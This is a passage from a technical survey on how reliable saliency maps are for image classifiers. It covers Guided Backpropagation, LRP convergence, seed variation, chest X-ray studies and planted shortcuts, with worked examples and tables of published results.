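An example with two pixels shows how discarding negative signals can turn complete disagreement into apparent agreement. Let the input be $(1, 0)$. Two classifiers, Model A and Model B, have the same hidden units, four of which are on. Their weight vectors have length 1 and lie at 67.5, 22.5, −22.5 and −67.5 degrees from the input:

$$w_1 = (0.38, 0.92), \quad w_2 = (0.92, 0.38), \quad w_3 = (0.92, -0.38), \quad w_4 = (0.38, -0.92)$$

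Model A has output weights $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and Model B has $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$. The raw gradient of Model A is $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 - w_4 = (0, 1.08)$, and the raw gradient of Model B is its negative. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the units with positive output weights, so it gives $w_1 + w_3$ for Model A and $w_2 + w_4$ for Model B.

| Map | Model A | Model B | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
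| Raw gradient | (0, 1.08) | (0, −1.08) | −1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1.31, 0.54) | (1.31, −0.54) | 0.71 |

Brightening the second pixel raises Model A's score and lowers Model B's by the same amount. The raw gradients show this exactly, but the Guided Backpropagation maps are largest at the first pixel, even though a small change in that pixel affects neither score. The two maps resemble each other because both resemble the input, each with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to it.

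The two guided maps become more similar as units are added. With 8 active units, spread evenly as before and with alternating output weights, their cosine is 0.92, and with 16 it is 0.98. The raw gradients remain exactly opposite. The raw maps would also count as identical under a score that ignores signs, but they would at least mark the pixel that matters.

The same mechanism could explain part of the rise from 0.239 to 0.377 that Bansal and colleagues measured. ResNet-R's raw map follows the outlines of the picture, so a map that redraws the picture will tend to match it.

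### Related rules built from non-negative matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found another way a saliency map can lose information about the class. Their proof concerns LRP's z+ rule, which counts only positive contributions when distributing the score, so each step back through the network multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Two other saliency methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, work the same way.

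Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of a single pattern. Whatever signal enters at the top, the same pattern comes out at the bottom, and only its overall strength varies. The convergence can be fast. Suppose every step multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the signals for "cat" and "dog" start as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with a cosine of 0. One step turns them into $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with a cosine of 0.8. After the second step they are $(5,4)$ and $(4,5)$, with a cosine of 0.976, and after the third the cosine is 0.997. Matrices with negative entries need not do this. A rotation, for example, would keep the two signals at right angles however often it was applied.

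This proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's matrices contain the network's own weights, many of them negative, and it removes negative signals with an extra ReLU between the matrices. This makes the calculation non-linear, so a single matrix cannot represent the whole chain. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat its failure as a separate case. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation was also insensitive to the later layers, but this happens because it recovers the input, as Nie and colleagues described.

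For the methods that converge, changing the explained class to a random one left the SSIM between the maps very close to 1, while it was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. Randomising layers also left it close to 1. Signals that started differently ended with cosines of at least 0.99. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the two LRP maps differed by 0.000371. The only modified method that did not converge was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input.

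Sixt and colleagues also report a bug in the Guided Backpropagation maps of Adebayo and colleagues, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the original claim of "no change" after randomisation. Khakzar and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their own test on 1,000 ImageNet images, so the broader finding doesn't depend on those maps. But Nie and colleagues saw differences between random and trained networks, which also suggests that "little change" would be more accurate.

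### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All four filter out negative signals and so combine the weights of active units in a way that points towards the input. The basic reason is easy to see in a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms. Let $a_i \ge 0$ be the signal that remains at active unit $i$. The map is $\sum_i a_i w_i$, and its dot product with the input is

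$$\Big(\sum_i a_i w_i\Big) \cdot x = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

Every $w_i \cdot x$ is positive because the units are on, so the total is positive whenever any signal remains. This holds for any weights, trained or random. With the raw gradient, the total can be negative because some coefficients can be negative.

For the map to be a good copy, the weights must also balance out in the other directions, which a positive dot product does not guarantee. Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights, but Zheng and colleagues proved their first theorem for any isotropic distribution, one that favours no direction. They tested the idea with Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions. In two dimensions, for example, the exact shape of the distribution matters little. If the weights lie evenly on a ring, the average active weight points exactly along the input. If they lie evenly in a square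 centred on zero, an input at 22.5 degrees gives an average at about 16 degrees.

A second theorem extends the argument from layer to layer. Roughly, the signal that arrives at a hidden layer lines up with that layer's activations, so the units that responded most strongly receive the largest coefficients in the backward pass. These units also have the weights closest in direction to their input. In the example above, using the activations as coefficients gives $(2, 0)$, which points in exactly the same direction as the input. Zheng and colleagues therefore examined large and small activations separately.

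On their account, randomising weights and removing them should also have different effects. Random weights still point in every direction, so they can still reconstruct the input. Removing weights leaves gaps, and Zheng and colleagues found that this did change the maps. Deleting the units at 67.5 and 22.5 degrees in the two-pixel example also changes Model B's map, which becomes $w_4$ alone, and its cosine with the input drops from 0.92 to 0.38. A method's maps can therefore depend on the network even if they barely change when its weights are randomised.

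Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the input a trained network uses. On this view, a random network's map looks like the picture because the network keeps most of the picture, while a trained network's map shows only what the network has not learned to discard. They support this view with a test called Key Information Sufficiency and with experiments on backdoors, which are hidden responses that a network learns during training and that a planted trigger sets off.

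Independent evidence supports part of this. In Nie and colleagues' tests of partly trained networks, the maps dropped more background when more of the convolutional layers were trained. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* measured the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a box around the object, using boxes that covered less than a third of the image. For a VGG-19, the share was 0.398 with Guided Backpropagation, 0.345 with the raw gradient and 0.518 with SmoothGrad. Pixels chosen at random would score below 0.33. Guided Backpropagation therefore favours the object somewhat, though an edge detector might too if the object had more detail than its surroundings.

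It is hard to tell whether a guided map shows the information a model uses. Model A and Model B receive the same information through the same hidden units and use it in opposite ways, yet their guided maps are similar. Showing that the information in a map is sufficient for a decision does not settle the question, because the whole image would also be sufficient. This test is more informative when the map leaves out much of the image. Backdoors provide a better test in this respect, because nothing in particular would make a network without the backdoor preserve the trigger.

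Sarpong and Commey are more cautious. They argue that a map that changes little with a model's parameters cannot by itself support strong claims about how that model reasons. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes the information a network keeps from the decision it makes. Suppose the Guided Backpropagation maps of two trained classifiers both omit a patch of grass that appears in the maps of random networks with the same designs. This is some evidence that both classifiers learned to discard the grass. If both maps show a dog, the classifiers may still differ in which features of the dog count for the label and which count against it.

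## Copies of one network trained from different random seeds

Training a network twice on the same images with the same settings produces two different networks if the random seed changes, because this number determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Copies trained from different seeds usually reach almost the same accuracy, but their raw gradient maps for the same photograph can look quite different. A user may well want de-noising to make these maps more alike, since the copies learned the same task from the same images.

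### The shared map and the spread around it

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained ensembles of 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, using three designs: VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101. For each test image, they computed one saliency map per network, took the mean map $\mu$, and measured the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each pixel across the networks. They then divided the size of the mean map by the size of the spread:

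$$r = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

When $r$ is 1, the pattern that the copies share is about as strong as a typical copy's departure from it.

The ratio also predicts how similar two copies' maps will be. Write the maps as $\mu + e_1$ and $\mu + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the effects of the two seeds. Each effect averages to zero, and the two are independent, so the dot product of the maps averages $\|\mu\|^2$. The squared length of each map averages $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$. If the lengths vary little from copy to copy, the expected cosine of the angle between the maps is about

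$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2} = \frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

The table gives the average ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured, with the cosines from this formula in brackets.

| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet-18, Imagenette | ResNet-101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.436 (0.16) | 0.555 (0.24) | 0.435 (0.16) | 0.585 (0.25) | 0.589 (0.26) | 0.444 (0.16) |
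| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 (0.27) | 0.742 (0.36) | 0.744 (0.36) | 0.725 (0.34) | 0.695 (0.33) | 0.577 (0.25) |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 0.627 (0.28) | 0.789 (0.38) | 0.878 (0.44) | 0.724 (0.34) | 0.681 (0.32) | 0.470 (0.18) |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 (0.40) | 1.593 (0.72) | 1.373 (0.65) | 1.370 (0.65) | 2.363 (0.85) | 3.171 (0.91) |

The raw gradient maps of two ResNet-18 copies on Imagenette therefore have an expected cosine of only about 0.26. This estimate is slightly too high because a mean over 30 maps still contains some seed noise. Thirty unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 0.18 instead of 0, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 0.24.

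Grad-CAM has the highest ratios, but its chance level may also be much higher. In its usual form, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so unrelated maps cannot cancel each other out. If every pixel were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.73 and the expected cosine 0.75. Only the two ResNets on Imagenette exceed that level. Real Grad-CAM maps are distributed differently, so the true chance level could be lower, but a cosine of 0.65 does not necessarily indicate agreement. The maps are also very coarse. For the 128-pixel Imagenette images, the last convolutional stage of a standard ResNet has only 4 by 4 positions.

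### Whether smoothing brings the copies together

Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients rather than to the raw gradient, so the effect of smoothing is the difference between the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad rows. For the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 0.435 for the raw gradient, 0.744 for Integrated Gradients and 0.878 for SmoothGrad, so most of the increase comes from Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad raised the ratio for all three designs on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, it made almost no difference for two designs and lowered the ratio from 0.577 to 0.470 for the ResNet-101.

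The rows also cover different images. To save computing time, Woerl and colleagues used the whole validation set for the raw gradient and Grad-CAM, a tenth of it for Integrated Gradients, and only 50 random images for SmoothGrad. The ratio varies considerably from image to image. If its standard deviation across images were 0.15, the average over 50 images would have a standard error of about 0.02. An error that size could explain the small differences on Imagenette, but not the larger changes for the ResNet-101.

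Smoothing does not necessarily increase agreement between copies. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average signed gradients, so they act separately on the shared map and on each seed's effect. The ratio rises if smoothing weakens the seed effects more than the shared map, and falls if it weakens them less. In the one-pixel examples, smoothing made classifiers A and B look more alike by removing A's ripples, but made A and C look less alike by removing the ripples they shared.

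Averaging over too few noisy images would also lower the ratio, because sampling error adds to the spread. That could make SmoothGrad look worse than Integrated Gradients, which has no sampling error.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared SmoothGrad with the raw gradient. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 50 ImageNet categories, giving each network a different 80 per cent of the images. Their first score is higher when two networks that both classify an image correctly have similar maps. SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and the raw gradient 0.40, so smoothing did not increase agreement. The score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the average distance between maps. The distance they describe cannot exceed 1, so no score should be below 0.5. Both reported scores are, so they are useful only for ranking.

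The second score measures how well the distance between two maps separates cases where both networks were right from cases where only one was. A score of 1 means that a distance threshold separates the two cases perfectly, and 0 means that it does not help. On ImageNet, the raw gradient scored 0.20 and SmoothGrad only 0.02, so a close match between SmoothGrad maps was almost no evidence that the networks agreed on the label. On CIFAR-10, the type of network affected the score far more than smoothing did. Both methods scored 0.15 for ordinary ResNet-18 networks, but for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, the raw gradient scored 0.81 and SmoothGrad 0.90.

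Ley, Tang and colleagues found a similarly small effect for networks trained on tables of financial data in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023). They trained 1,000 networks per dataset, changing only the starting weights. Two networks trained on home-equity loan data shared about 62 per cent of their five most important features, with matching signs, when the team used raw gradients, and 65 per cent when it used SmoothGrad.

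### Noise or a real difference

How a user should treat seed variation depends on what they are studying. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a classifier to learn about the world, for example to find out which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. The seed has nothing to do with tumours, so for this researcher its effect on the map is noise. But a hospital that wants to know why its own classifier flagged a patient needs an explanation of that particular network, including the seed's effects on it.

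On the second reading, differences between raw gradient maps are always real in the sense that the copies must compute different functions near that image, because the gradient calculation involves no randomness. For methods that do use random numbers, such as SmoothGrad, a user has to separate differences between the copies from randomness in the method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, by giving the model and the explanation method separate seeds.

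In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) also attribute the variation to the networks. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks had produced a map, and turned its accuracy $a$ into a consistency score, $1 - 2|a - 0.5|$. For DenseNet-121 networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the average consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. For several kinds of neural network trained on handwritten digits, it was close to zero. Support vector machines, classifiers whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94 on the digits with SHAP. Because SHAP was consistent for these machines, it cannot be the main source of the inconsistency.

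However, the consistency score does not reliably measure how similar two maps look. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in one corner, the classifier could identify them perfectly even if the maps were otherwise identical. If the second network's map for each image were the first network's map for a different image, the classifier would do no better than chance, even though the two networks' maps would differ for every image.

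Woerl and colleagues' experiments with different designs also suggest that the variation comes from the networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio was highest for simple linear networks and dropped sharply when the team added ReLUs or max-pooling. It also fell with depth and rose with width. In another experiment, giving every ResNet-18 the same starting weights raised the average ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, or from about 0.33 to 0.41 in expected cosine. The random order of the training images alone can therefore produce much of the variation.

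Two networks can compute different functions without relying on different evidence for a label. For example, adding the same function to every logit changes a network's gradients but not its probabilities. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that a two-class classifier's gradients can similarly change while its labels stay the same. They take an unrelated bounded function and shift it up or down by a constant in each region where the original classifier assigns a single label, so that the function's sign gives that label. The new classifier keeps the unrelated function's gradients everywhere except in a thin strip along the decision boundary.

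*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which choose a series of actions, and verified that they behaved identically in their original setting. Their saliency maps still differed, and so did their behaviour when the setting changed. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models that work in different ways.

Black and colleagues also measured how large the differences are in practice. For small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the raw gradient maps of one image in two networks had an average SSIM of 0.25, while the maps of two different images in the same network averaged 0.50. By this measure, changing the network altered the map more than changing the image did. Maps from their tissue-image classifiers were much more consistent across networks, with an SSIM of 0.82 between networks and 0.18 between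 images. But those networks all started from the same ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, so they shared most of their training before the seeds could make any difference.

Saliency maps from different networks still disagree when the networks have nearly identical accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They varied the starting weights, the order of the images and the dropout (randomly switching off units during training), first separately and then together. They compared the highest-scoring pixels only when two networks gave an image the same label. The overlap hardly changed when they tightened the accuracy limit from 3 percentage points below the best network to 0.1. On tables of data, different starting weights reduced the overlap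 most, but on images the three sources of randomness had similar effects.

The expected overlap between the top 10 per cent of values in two unrelated maps is 10 per cent, whatever the size of the maps. Larger maps only make the overlap less variable. This contradicts Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that accidental overlap is more likely on images because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 values.

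### Averaging over networks

If seed variation is noise, the obvious remedy is to train many copies and average their maps. The mean of $n$ independent maps keeps the shared pattern and divides the spread by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio becomes $r\sqrt{n}$. Two separate groups of $n$ networks then have average maps with an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{nr^2}{1+nr^2}$$

For the raw gradient of the ResNet-18 on Imagenette, this rises from 0.26 for single networks to 0.78 for groups of 10 and 0.91 for groups of 30. The ResNet-101, with a ratio of 0.444, would need about 46 networks per group to reach 0.9.

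The average of the networks' raw gradient maps is the gradient of their average score, just as a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a score averaged over noisy copies of an image. The average map therefore correctly explains an ensemble that averages its members' scores, but it may explain any single member badly.

Suppose half the networks recognise a dog by its head and the other half by its legs, with maps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, looks like the map of a classifier that uses both parts, but none of the networks does. The ratio can't be used to detect the split either, because it is 1 both here and when every network uses both parts equally with random noise of the same size. Averaging is worse when the maps have opposite signs, because the values cancel and a pixel that matters to every network can disappear from the average.

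Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a measure of spread with any averaged map, such as the standard deviation across networks or the share of networks in which each pixel scores among the highest. The second measure would show that the head and the legs are each highlighted in half the maps, but a user would have to look at individual maps to see that they are never highlighted together.

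Averaging also keeps any error that all the networks share. For Guided Backpropagation in a random network with 256 filters, the copy of the photograph was about 1.5 times as strong as the noise. Using this ratio as $r$ gives an expected cosine of about 0.69 between two untrained networks, well above any of the raw gradient results in the table. Averaging each map over 30 untrained networks would raise the cosine above 0.98, because the maps would all contain the photograph, even though none of the networks had learned anything.

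Averaging also cannot supply information that is missing from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific discovery, trained networks that differed only in their seeds and made similar predictions on the observed inputs. The variance of their gradients exceeded 0.01, so the standard deviation was at least as large as most of the true gradients, which were around 0.1. The data did not determine the gradients, and when that happens the average depends on the training procedure as well as the data. The same could happen with photographs, because changing a single pixel usually produces an image unlike anything in the training set.

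Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods add noise to the weights of one trained network instead. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) averages the maps of many such altered copies. The copies' weights stay close to those of the original network, whereas separate training runs can produce very different weights. Adding noise can still increase agreement between networks trained from different seeds. On the home-equity data, Ley and colleagues added noise to the constant terms in each network's first layer, and the agreement between raw gradients rose from about 0.62 to 0.74 with little change in accuracy. In some of their tests, adding more noise continued to increase agreement even as accuracy fell, so greater agreement can come from making the models worse.

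### Seed variation as a limit on other comparisons

Seed variation also limits how similar the maps of two different kinds of network can be. Let $c_A$ be the expected cosine between two copies of design or training method A, and $c_B$ the same for B. If the seeds are independent, the expected cosine between one network of each kind is about

$$\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B)\,\sqrt{c_A c_B}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean maps. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are both 0.26, single networks of the two kinds would score only 0.26 on average even if the mean maps were identical. A low score between two models is thus weak evidence that their training made them different.

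Bansal and colleagues had only one ordinary and one adversarially trained network of each design, so they could not measure how similar the maps from two copies of the same network would be. Black and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.25 between copies of a small network. This is close to the 0.239 between the ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-R, but the images and networks are too different for a direct comparison. A second ordinary ResNet-50, trained from another seed, would have shown how much of the gap between the raw maps came from adversarial training. Comparing the de-noised maps of the two ordinary networks would also have shown whether de-noising makes an ordinary network's map more like a robust network's than like another copy's.

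## Medical models and models with hidden shortcuts

If two networks highlight the same part of a lung in a chest X-ray, a radiologist may treat the match as a second opinion. An engineer may decide that a new network is safe to use because its maps match those of a trusted one. Both conclusions can harm patients if the match comes from the saliency method rather than from the networks themselves. Researchers have tested the first kind of comparison on chest X-rays and the second on networks trained to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has no real connection with it.

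### Chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. For each task they trained two copies of Inception v3 and one DenseNet-121, all starting from ImageNet weights. They used SSIM to compare the maps from the two Inception copies, and to compare Inception maps with DenseNet maps. They also ran the parameter randomisation test on one Inception network.

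The trained networks performed about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.889 to 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For agreement between trained networks, the team set a minimum SSIM of 0.5. For the random weights, each method's limit was the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of the trained network's maps, and a method passed if the fully random network scored below it. This limit is a useful chance-level score because it measures how similar maps of different X-rays look. The table gives the limits in brackets.

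| Method | SSIM with random network, pneumothorax | SSIM with random network, pneumonia | Retrained copies above 0.5 | Different designs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | 0.173 (0.200) | Neither task | Neither task |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | 0.253 (0.315) | Neither task | Neither task |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | 0.234 (0.299) | Pneumonia only | Neither task |
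| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | 0.369 (0.542) | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | 0.723 (0.646) | Both tasks | Pneumonia only |

XRAI divides the image into regions and scores each region as a whole. On both tasks, it gave the highest agreement between retrained copies and between designs. But it also gave the highest agreement with a random network. On the pneumothorax task, the trained Inception network's maps scored 0.814 for agreement with a random Inception network's, but below 0.5 with those of the other trained design. One likely reason for the agreement with random networks is that XRAI takes its regions from the image, so every network's map has the same boundaries.

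Agreement of this kind is weak evidence, as a short calculation shows. A match between two maps changes the odds that the networks share evidence by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared evidence})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{no shared evidence})}$$

Suppose a method produces matching maps for 95 per cent of the pairs of classifiers that share evidence and 90 per cent of the pairs that do not. A match then multiplies the odds that two classifiers share evidence by only 1.06. If the second figure were 10 per cent, a match would multiply those odds by 9.5. Comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's gives a rough idea of the second figure.

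SmoothGrad did not make the retrained copies look alike. Their average SSIM was 0.176 on one task and 0.270 on the other, the lowest of the eight methods, including the raw gradient. Both figures are below SmoothGrad's score for two different X-rays, about 0.31. Yet smoothing made the maps more similar to those of a random network on both tasks, and more than doubled the similarity for pneumothorax. This increase was not a sign of shared learning. The paper does not explain it. The version of SmoothGrad it describes also blurs the finished maps, which the original method does not do, so the result may not apply to other versions.

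Guided Backpropagation raised the agreement between copies on the pneumonia task, where it exceeded 0.5 and the raw gradient did not. Its score with a fully random network was only 0.234, so much of that agreement depends on training, though some of it may come from the ImageNet weights that both copies started with. The method passed the weight test, but its score stayed above the limit until the last block became random, and on the pneumothorax task it then passed by only 0.004. The raw gradient failed the same task by 0.011. It is hard to tell whether these margins are meaningful, because the paper lists the same spread for the scores and the limits of all eight methods on that task, which looks like a copying error.

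The low agreement between SmoothGrad maps does not seem specific to SSIM. An earlier pilot by the same team, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation on the pneumonia images. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients gave the least similar maps across the two designs, and Grad-CAM gave the most similar.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes reproducibility across architectures on chest X-rays as "consistently low". This is true for pneumothorax, where none of the eight methods reached 0.5, but three did for pneumonia. Results outside medicine also vary. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each of several designs to reproduce judgements of whether images look authentic. LIME maps from copies of the same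 design had an average correlation of about 0.85.

### Plausible maps and correct diagnoses

A saliency map of a medical image can also look right for reasons unrelated to the evidence the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or the way researchers prepared the image. In a chest X-ray study, Arun and colleagues made a fixed map by averaging the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' X-rays. This map used neither the patient's image nor a classifier, but it located the abnormality better than every saliency method except XRAI.

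A model's performance can also change while its saliency maps stay the same. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6 per cent without changing its saliency maps. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8 per cent of the time.

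In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps help to spot individual mistakes. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each network there and at two other sites, in the USA and Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on a particular region of the chest, allowing for the region's size. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the area under the curve by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals. Two networks whose maps both fall on the expected part of the chest could therefore differ considerably in accuracy.

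### Planted shortcuts

Researchers don't know for certain which evidence an ordinary medical network uses. To get around this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on known shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. Each shortcut was added to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

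To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured the percentage that moved to the shortcut's class. They called a network spurious if this percentage was above 85 per cent, and normal if it was below 10 per cent for every class and all three shortcuts. Each result is an average over five networks with different seeds.

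Let $x$ be an image without the shortcut and $x'$ the same image with it. Let $E_s$ and $E_c$ be the maps of a shortcut network and a clean network, and let $t$ be an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues computed four SSIM scores:

$$\text{CCM} = \mathrm{SSIM}(E_s(x), E_c(x)), \qquad \text{FAM} = \mathrm{SSIM}(E_s(x'), E_c(x'))$$

$$\text{K-SSD} = \mathrm{SSIM}(E_s(x'), t), \qquad \text{FAM-GT} = \mathrm{SSIM}(E_c(x'), t)$$

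The first, the cause-for-concern measure, represents an engineer who does not know about the shortcut and has only ordinary images to look at. If it is high, the faulty network's maps will look normal. The second and fourth measure false alarms, and the third measures how well a map marks a shortcut that is present. The cause-for-concern scores were:

| Shortcut and task | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation |
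|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, bone age | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Tag, knee | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Blur, bone age | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Blur, knee | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

SmoothGrad, with 50 copies and 15 per cent noise, made almost no difference. Its scores were slightly higher than the raw gradient's in three cases and slightly lower in the other three. Guided Backpropagation raised every score by between 0.22 and 0.44, making the clean and faulty networks look substantially more alike.

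Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. The raw gradient's SSIM scores fall between 0.2 and 0.4, which they regard as weak similarity. This may not mean that it detects the shortcut, because copies trained from different seeds can differ as much. The team did not report how similar the maps of its five clean networks were. If two clean networks also scored about 0.37 on bone age, an engineer would learn nothing from a low score.

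A high score can also occur when the saliency method is working correctly. When the tag is absent, the faulty network has to use something else, and it may well use the same bones as the clean network. The maps could then be right about that image and still mislead an engineer about what the network will do when a tag appears. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a classifier of sheep and cows that learned to associate a red patch with one of the two animals. When the classifier mistook a sheep for a cow, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because the test image contained no patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images.

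### When the shortcut is in the image

Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut when someone examines an image that contains it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy. The paper compared the network's saliency maps with an ideal map of the background, weighted by the network's response to the background without an animal. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both had an SSIM of 0.83 with this ideal map, and Guided Backpropagation had 0.82, so de-noising made almost no difference.

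The 2022 experiments show why such a success can mislead. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag best, with K-SSD scores of 0.76 to 0.88, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. This is expected, because the method partly redraws the image, and a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. The raw gradient can also mislead. On tagged dog photographs, its map of the shortcut network had an SSIM of 0.71 with the ideal map of the tag, while its map of the clean network scored 0.76, so an engineer who trusted these maps would have suspected the wrong network.

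The blurred background was much harder to find. K-SSD scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 for the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. Some bone-age tables in the appendix have undefined labels, and they appear to give the same Guided Backpropagation score as 0.92 instead of 0.13. Only the lower scores support the main text's conclusion that the methods are poor at detecting blur.

Some researchers use agreement between maps to detect shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by its authors on classifiers that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They compared maps for the disease with maps for sex and race, and took alignment as a sign that the classifiers exploited demographic features. Here, misleading agreement would make researchers suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist, rather than falsely reassure them. If a method simply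 traced the outline of the brain, the maps for disease and sex would match even if the diagnosis did not depend on sex.

### Differences that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed the pessimistic conclusion about unknown shortcuts. They argued that the cause-for-concern measure is hard to interpret. In their test, artificial maps that revealed the shortcut perfectly scored 0.991, almost the same as maps of pure noise, which scored 0.996.

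The second figure is odd, because Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.00023 between two random images. One possible cause is $L$, the range of values in the SSIM formula. If the software sets $L$ to 255 for maps whose values run from 0 to 1, then $C_2$ is 58.5, and two independent fields of uniform noise score about 0.997. The objection may therefore apply more to a software setting than to SSIM.

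Their second argument is stronger. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an Integrated Gradients map which kind of network had produced it. They used 70 networks of each kind for training and the remaining 30 of each for testing. On images of three-dimensional shapes that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its class, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time, though the researchers could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps. On the corresponding images of flat shapes, accuracy was only 59 to 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

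Two maps can thus look alike and still contain enough information to tell the networks apart. This does not solve the engineer's problem, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut, and an engineer who had those would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues also did not test SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation, so it is unknown whether de-noising would preserve the hidden differences.

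### Networks trained on unrelated pictures

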